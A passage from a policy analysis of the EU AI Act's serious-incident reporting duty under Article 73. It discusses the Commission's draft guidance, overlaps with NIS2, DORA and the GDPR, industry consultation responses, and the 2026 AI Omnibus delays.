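Some of the gaps are harmless. A severity field matters less when every report should concern a serious incident, and a title is easy to add later. Losing the causal categories is more serious. Perset and colleagues let submitters choose among direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Their example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from an AI tool, which is almost the same as the Commission's first example of indirect causation. Without a tick-box for such cases, someone has to read the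 free text in every report to count them.

The EU template covers follow-up better than the OECD framework, which lacks fields for root causes, planned investigations and the review of the risk assessment. This difference is reasonable because anyone can submit a report under the OECD framework, while the EU template is for providers, who can examine their own systems. Perset and colleagues expect countries to add such questions and designed the OECD framework to complement national systems. Even so, the Commission aligned its form much more closely with medical-device reporting than with the OECD framework.

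### When another law already requires a report

In paragraphs 57 to 63 the European Commission applies the Article 73(9) exemption, which leaves providers with an equivalent duty elsewhere only fundamental-rights infringements to report, to three laws:

- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers organisations that provide essential services, such as water and electricity. They must report incidents that significantly disrupt those services, or could, within 24 hours.
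- NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no more than a month after that.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major IT incidents.

The Commission's example for DORA is a lending model that uses postcodes and so systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. A bank that built the model itself is both its provider and a financial firm. It must report discrimination by the model under the AI Act, while a crash that stops it from processing loans falls under DORA. The division works well here because a model can discriminate without any IT fault. The AI authorities also miss very little, since credit scoring rarely causes deaths or property damage.

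The exemption is harder to justify for infrastructure, because it removes deaths, injuries and damage from AI Act reporting along with disruptions, while CER and NIS2 are mainly about disruption. Suppose an AI system that controls traffic lights turns two of them green at once and a driver dies. Traffic may be flowing again within the hour, so there may be no significant disruption to report under CER. Under paragraph 57, there would be no report under the AI Act either. The Act requires the other reporting duty to be "equivalent", but the Commission doesn't explain why a duty to report disruptions is equivalent to a duty to report deaths.

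The Commission also seems to apply the exemption to the wrong companies. Under Article 73(9), the exemption depends on whether the provider has an equivalent reporting duty (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but paragraphs 57 and 60 of the draft exempt AI systems in whole sectors, including road traffic, water, gas and electricity. A grid operator may well have to report under NIS2 when the small firm that sold it the AI system does not. Paragraph 61 is similarly confused. It refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", although an AI system cannot be a financial entity. Guidance can't widen an exemption in the Act, so a provider with no equivalent reporting duty of its own should still report under Article 73 in full.

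This also helps with a conflict in the draft. Paragraphs 17 and 18 treat some incidents reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act, if an AI system caused an irreversible disruption. Paragraph 17 covers providers that filed the NIS2 report themselves, and paragraph 18 covers providers that learn of a report filed by someone else, typically a customer. But under paragraph 60, providers of AI for critical infrastructure report only fundamental-rights infringements, so they would not have to report the disruption under the AI Act in either case.

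To reconcile paragraphs 17 and 18 with paragraph 60, it seems better to limit paragraph 60 to providers that are themselves subject to NIS2. The small firm in paragraph 18 would then have to report the wrecked substation within two days, and the grid operator that built its own system would not. Paragraph 17 would still matter for AI in Annex I products, because Article 73(9) covers only Annex III. Alternatively, paragraphs 17 and 18 could be read as only classifying incidents, while paragraph 60 determines who reports, but then it's hard to see why a provider should care about the classification.

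The Commission postpones guidance on several other overlaps. In paragraph 64 it promises to explain later how Article 73 fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance when a high-risk system leaks personal data, and with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. It also lists NIS2, although it already addressed that overlap in paragraph 60. The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act is now the most pressing, because since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning of severe security incidents within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If a hacker disables the AI component that keeps a lift's doors from closing on people, and someone is badly hurt, the maker may eventually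 have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the rules on lifts. In paragraph 66 the Commission accepts that providers of AI in lifts, machinery and toys may have to report the same incident twice, and it again leaves the details for later.

Paragraph 67 places AI in cars, aircraft and ships outside Article 73, so there is no overlap with other regimes to resolve for these products. Perset and colleagues illustrate "direct cause" with a self-driving car that misreads road signals and crashes, but the car's manufacturer would not have to report that crash under the AI Act.

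## The consultation and the delay, November 2025 to December 2026

The Commission seems to have left most of the blanks in the draft guidance for respondents to fill. In question 26 of the consultation, for example, the AI Office asks for more signs that a deployer can't reach the provider. The other unfinished lists and the half-sentence about notified bodies also have matching questions. Only paragraph 54, the note about an alert system, has none.

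### The questionnaire

The AI Office took comments for six weeks, in English only. Its questionnaire has 38 questions in five sections: definitions, practical examples, overlapping duties for Annex III systems, overlapping duties for Annex I systems, and the reporting template. Respondents could answer as few questions as they liked. They had up to 2,000 characters for some questions about overlaps, but only 500, or about 80 words, to explain why they disagreed with the draft's examples. Pandit (2025) published a longer version of the answers from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, as *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*, citing an "extremely short character limit".

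The format also steered respondents towards the examples rather than the rules behind them. In question 9, respondents could agree or disagree with the three examples of large-scale fundamental-rights infringements, but no question covered whether an infringement should have to be large-scale. Anyone who thought one wrongful arrest should be enough would have had to argue it in an 80-word box meant for something else.

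The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the results, using aggregated data and quoting nobody.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) represents banks, brokers and investors in wholesale finance. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), it answered 16 of the 38 questions and accepted the draft's examples for critical infrastructure but little else. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, asked for proportionate rules that fit with existing EU law. Both represent companies that would have to file the reports, so their objections are good evidence of where companies would find the draft hard to apply, but not of what equality bodies or consumer groups thought of it.

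### Causation that is both likely and indirect

AFME finds it confusing that the draft combines "likely to be causal" with indirect causation and gives no numbers for either. Vague terms were already a common complaint. DLA Piper reported in October 2025 that industry had broadly criticized the Act's definition of a serious incident.

Both ideas come from the Act, so the Commission can't drop them. "Indirect" refers to the number of steps between the error and the harm, and "likely" to how sure the provider has to be. But AFME has a point about the combination, because uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 70% chance that its credit-scoring tool marked down applicants from one region, and a 70% chance that, if so, its loan officers followed the scores. The chance that the tool led to the refusals is then only 49%. That fails the stricter of the draft's two standards,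 "more probable", even though each step is likely, but it surely meets the Act's own standard, a "reasonable likelihood".

A percentage in the guidance wouldn't help much, since few providers could calculate one within 15 days. It would be better to delete "more probable" and adopt MDCG's rule of reporting when in doubt, because a provider can later mark a mistaken report "non-reportable".

### The meaning of "large scale"

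AFME complains that paragraph 26 limits reports to large-scale infringements while other passages seem to cover single incidents, presumably including the refused loan in paragraph 13. It wants objective criteria and gives the 5% figure for property damage as an example.

That figure is an unpromising model because it is only a minimum, and a number for discrimination would be harder to choose. A biased CV sorter at a small firm would never reach a threshold of 100 people. With a threshold of 1% of applicants, a recruitment site with a million users could wrongly reject 9,000 of them without having to report it. Reading "large scale" as "systematic" avoids both problems.

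AFME also asks whether the scale condition applies to deployers. It should, because Article 26(5) uses the same defined term, "serious incident". But if ten small firms use the same CV sorter and each notices a few odd rejections, it may be that none of them has a large-scale infringement to report, and the provider may never see the pattern. Article 26(5) partly makes up for this by also requiring deployers to inform the provider and the authority when they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights.

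BSA wants companies to report only "genuinely serious harms", and warns that the system will become noisy and costly if they have to report "every time an AI model hiccups". The European Commission makes much the same argument in paragraph 25, where it defends its narrow reading of fundamental-rights infringements. The Act does not require companies to report a malfunction that harms nobody. But BSA's worry is understandable, because paragraph 12 lists "temporary system downtime" as an incident or malfunction without repeating that it must cause serious harm to be reportable. Adding a sentence there to say so would probably resolve the worry.

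### The deployer's 24 hours

AFME finds it unclear why deployers get only 24 hours when providers get 15 days. The difference is fairly well justified, because the deployer only has to pass on what it knows, while the provider has to work out whether its system caused the harm. If the 15 days run from the day the deployer became aware, a slow deployer could also use up much of the provider's time.

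The start of the 24 hours is less clear. Article 26(5) applies once a deployer has "identified" a serious incident, so a bank that sees a strange pattern of refusals can probably investigate before the period begins. The draft sets no limit on that investigation, which could last months. The Commission could start the period when the deployer has reasonable grounds for suspicion, but 24 hours would then be very short, and AFME's complaint would be much stronger.

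AFME also wants confirmation that exemptions for equivalent reports, such as those under DORA, still apply when a deployer takes over the provider's duty. This seems right, because a bank that takes the provider's place already reports under DORA, and "mutatis mutandis" should extend the exemption along with the duty.

AFME also suggests that a provider's report should make the deployer's report unnecessary. Guidance can't do that, because Article 26(5) requires the deployer to inform the authorities as well. The Commission could at least accept a one-line notice that refers to the provider's report.

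### Repairs during an incident

AFME points out that dealing with an incident generally means updating software, replacing hardware or changing configurations. Paragraph 43 lists these same changes as ones that could spoil the evidence. AFME would restrict only action that "may significantly affect" an investigation.

The Act's wording is "may affect", so the Commission can't simply insert "significantly". Providers also have little need for the extra word, because they can notify the authorities and make the repair on the same day.

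AFME could have made a better argument for its position from the wording of Article 73(6), which restricts an "investigation which involves altering the AI system". An emergency repair is not an investigation, so if "any change" in paragraph 42 includes repairs, the Commission has gone further than the Act. Notifying the authority before a repair is still sensible, but the Commission should recommend it as good practice, not present it as a requirement of the Act.

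AFME also seems to want the Commission to remove the 24-hour limit for responding to authorities and require only a response "within a reasonable time". The Commission can do so because the limit is not in the Act.

### Reporting the same incident twice

AFME's broadest demand is that companies should report each incident only once. It considers DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act "always" equivalent to Article 73, and says it can't identify any incident that those three laws don't cover, except fundamental-rights infringements. It argues that reports of those infringements would also be duplicates because of the GDPR, so it wants the exemption in Article 73(9) to cover them too.

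The Commission has no power to do this, because Article 73(9) expressly keeps the requirement to file those reports, and the legislators did not change that rule when they amended the Act in 2026.

AFME is also wrong about the GDPR, as one of its own examples shows. A recruitment tool runs on another company's general-purpose model. After an update to that model, the tool repeatedly rejects candidates from one group. Article 33 of the GDPR requires companies to report personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, and this example involves no such failure. The tool may break other GDPR rules, such as those on automated decisions, but those rules don't make the company report itself. Employment law, which AFME also mentions, lets rejected candidates sue but doesn't generally require an employer to tell an authority that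 it has discriminated. If the Commission accepted AFME's proposal, it might never hear about this incident.

AFME's second example is closer to duplicate reporting. A fault in a bank's data feeds makes information about customers in one area incomplete or inaccurate, and the credit-scoring system then repeatedly scores them wrongly. Losing or corrupting personal data can be a breach under the GDPR, so the bank might have to report to the data protection authority as well. That authority would still want to know about the data, while the other would want to know about the refused loans.

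AFME's best idea here is that if the EU sets up a central hub for incident reports, the hub should also accept AI Act reports, with financial authorities passing on duplicates. This would save companies work without keeping anything from the authorities, and it needs no wider exemption.

AFME also proposes a correction to paragraph 61, which wrongly describes some AI systems as financial entities. AFME would call them "ICT systems deployed by financial entities". This wording makes sense, but it would still exempt a software firm merely because the bank that bought its credit-scoring system reports under DORA.

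### Missing fields in the form

AFME wants fewer reports but a longer form. It would add the categories of personal data involved, the legal basis for processing them, whether the system made automated decisions, the date of the last data protection impact assessment, and who was responsible for the data. Many providers couldn't complete these fields. If a supermarket chain uses software to sort CVs, the chain normally chooses the legal basis and carries out the assessment, and the software's provider may know nothing about either.

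Two of AFME's other requests are more useful. One is a field for the reference number of any related report, such as a GDPR notification, which would let two authorities match their files. The other is a secure way to attach logs, model versions and dataset versions. This would bring the form closer to the OECD framework and preserve some of the evidence before a repair. AFME doesn't ask for a field for the affected group.

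### New dates for high-risk systems

Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when Article 73 was due to take effect. But in November 2025, the month the consultation closed, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say the delay was mainly because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems.

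*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission wanted the rules to apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. Rules for Annex III systems, such as CV sorters, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. Rules for Annex I systems, such as AI safety components in lifts, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for Annex III.

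Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the delayed Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, there are no high-risk systems for Article 73 to cover.

It would be strange if the reporting duty already applied to CV sorters just because Annex III lists them. Providers would have to report incidents with systems that don't yet have to meet any safety requirements, and deployers would have no duty to tell providers about those incidents, because Article 26 is in Section 3. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start of the reporting duty.

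Even then, Article 73 may cover few systems at first. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An Irish firm that launches a CV sorter in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2029 with no duty to report that it screens out women. Redesigning the sorter to remove the bias might even trigger that duty, which could discourage the firm from doing so. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to Orrick.

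The AI Omnibus also makes paragraph 66 of the draft, on machinery, lifts and toys, out of date. The legislators have moved machinery to the part of Annex I to which most of the Act doesn't apply. The Commission must write the reporting duty into the machinery rules instead, as Holistic AI's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains. Lifts and toys remain in their original part of the annex. The Commission may eventually spare their makers some double reporting, because the AI Omnibus lets it limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection.

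### Reports that go to the AI Office

The new Article 75(1a) sends reports to the AI Office, and not to national authorities, when the provider is under that office's exclusive supervision. This covers two kinds of AI system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or group developed both;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves.

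The first category has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for many systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Most of AFME's members will therefore probably notice little difference.

A provider's choice of model can therefore determine where it reports. If the Irish firm built its CV sorter on its own model, and the sorter screened out women in Spain, Poland and Italy, the firm would send one report to the AI Office. If it built the sorter on another company's model, as in AFME's recruitment example, it would still have to send three reports to national authorities. The deadlines are the same in both cases.

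A single report is simpler, and the AI Office is well placed to notice a problem that crosses borders. But Article 75(1a) requires it to pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. For the Irish firm, that is the Irish authority, even though the sorter may not have harmed anyone in Ireland. The article doesn't mention the authorities in Spain, Poland and Italy. Most of Article 73 continues to apply with the necessary adjustments, so the AI Office may still have to inform bodies that protect fundamental rights, but it is unclear in which countries.

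The deployer may fill this gap. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider, so the Spanish supermarket chain would still inform national authorities under Article 26(5). Its notice could be the only one that reaches the countries where the women applied. This is a strong reason to reject AFME's suggestion that a deployer should not have to report if the provider does.

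It is also unclear where the chain should report if it can't reach the firm and has to take over its duties. Article 75(1a) refers only to providers, and the chain is not under the AI Office's supervision, so the national authorities seem the natural choice. The final guidance should confirm this.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c), as act legal explains. From December 2027, a company that sells a recruitment tool built on its own leading model could therefore have to report to the same office under both Article 55 and Article 73.

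### The draft in 2026

In August 2026, a year after the legal deadline for the guidance, Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft. It is unclear whether the Commission has since finalised it or published the summary of responses. Paragraph 38 of the draft only repeats the Act's deadlines, although Latvijas Banka describes the draft as explaining when a provider counts as aware of an incident.

The new dates give the Commission time to rewrite the draft properly. The European Parliament and Council gave it until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on post-market monitoring, in which providers track how their systems perform after sale. They set no new deadline for the guidance on serious incidents. It would make sense to finish both together, because providers will find many incidents through that monitoring. But if both were finished in September 2027, providers of Annex III systems would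 have only three months to prepare.
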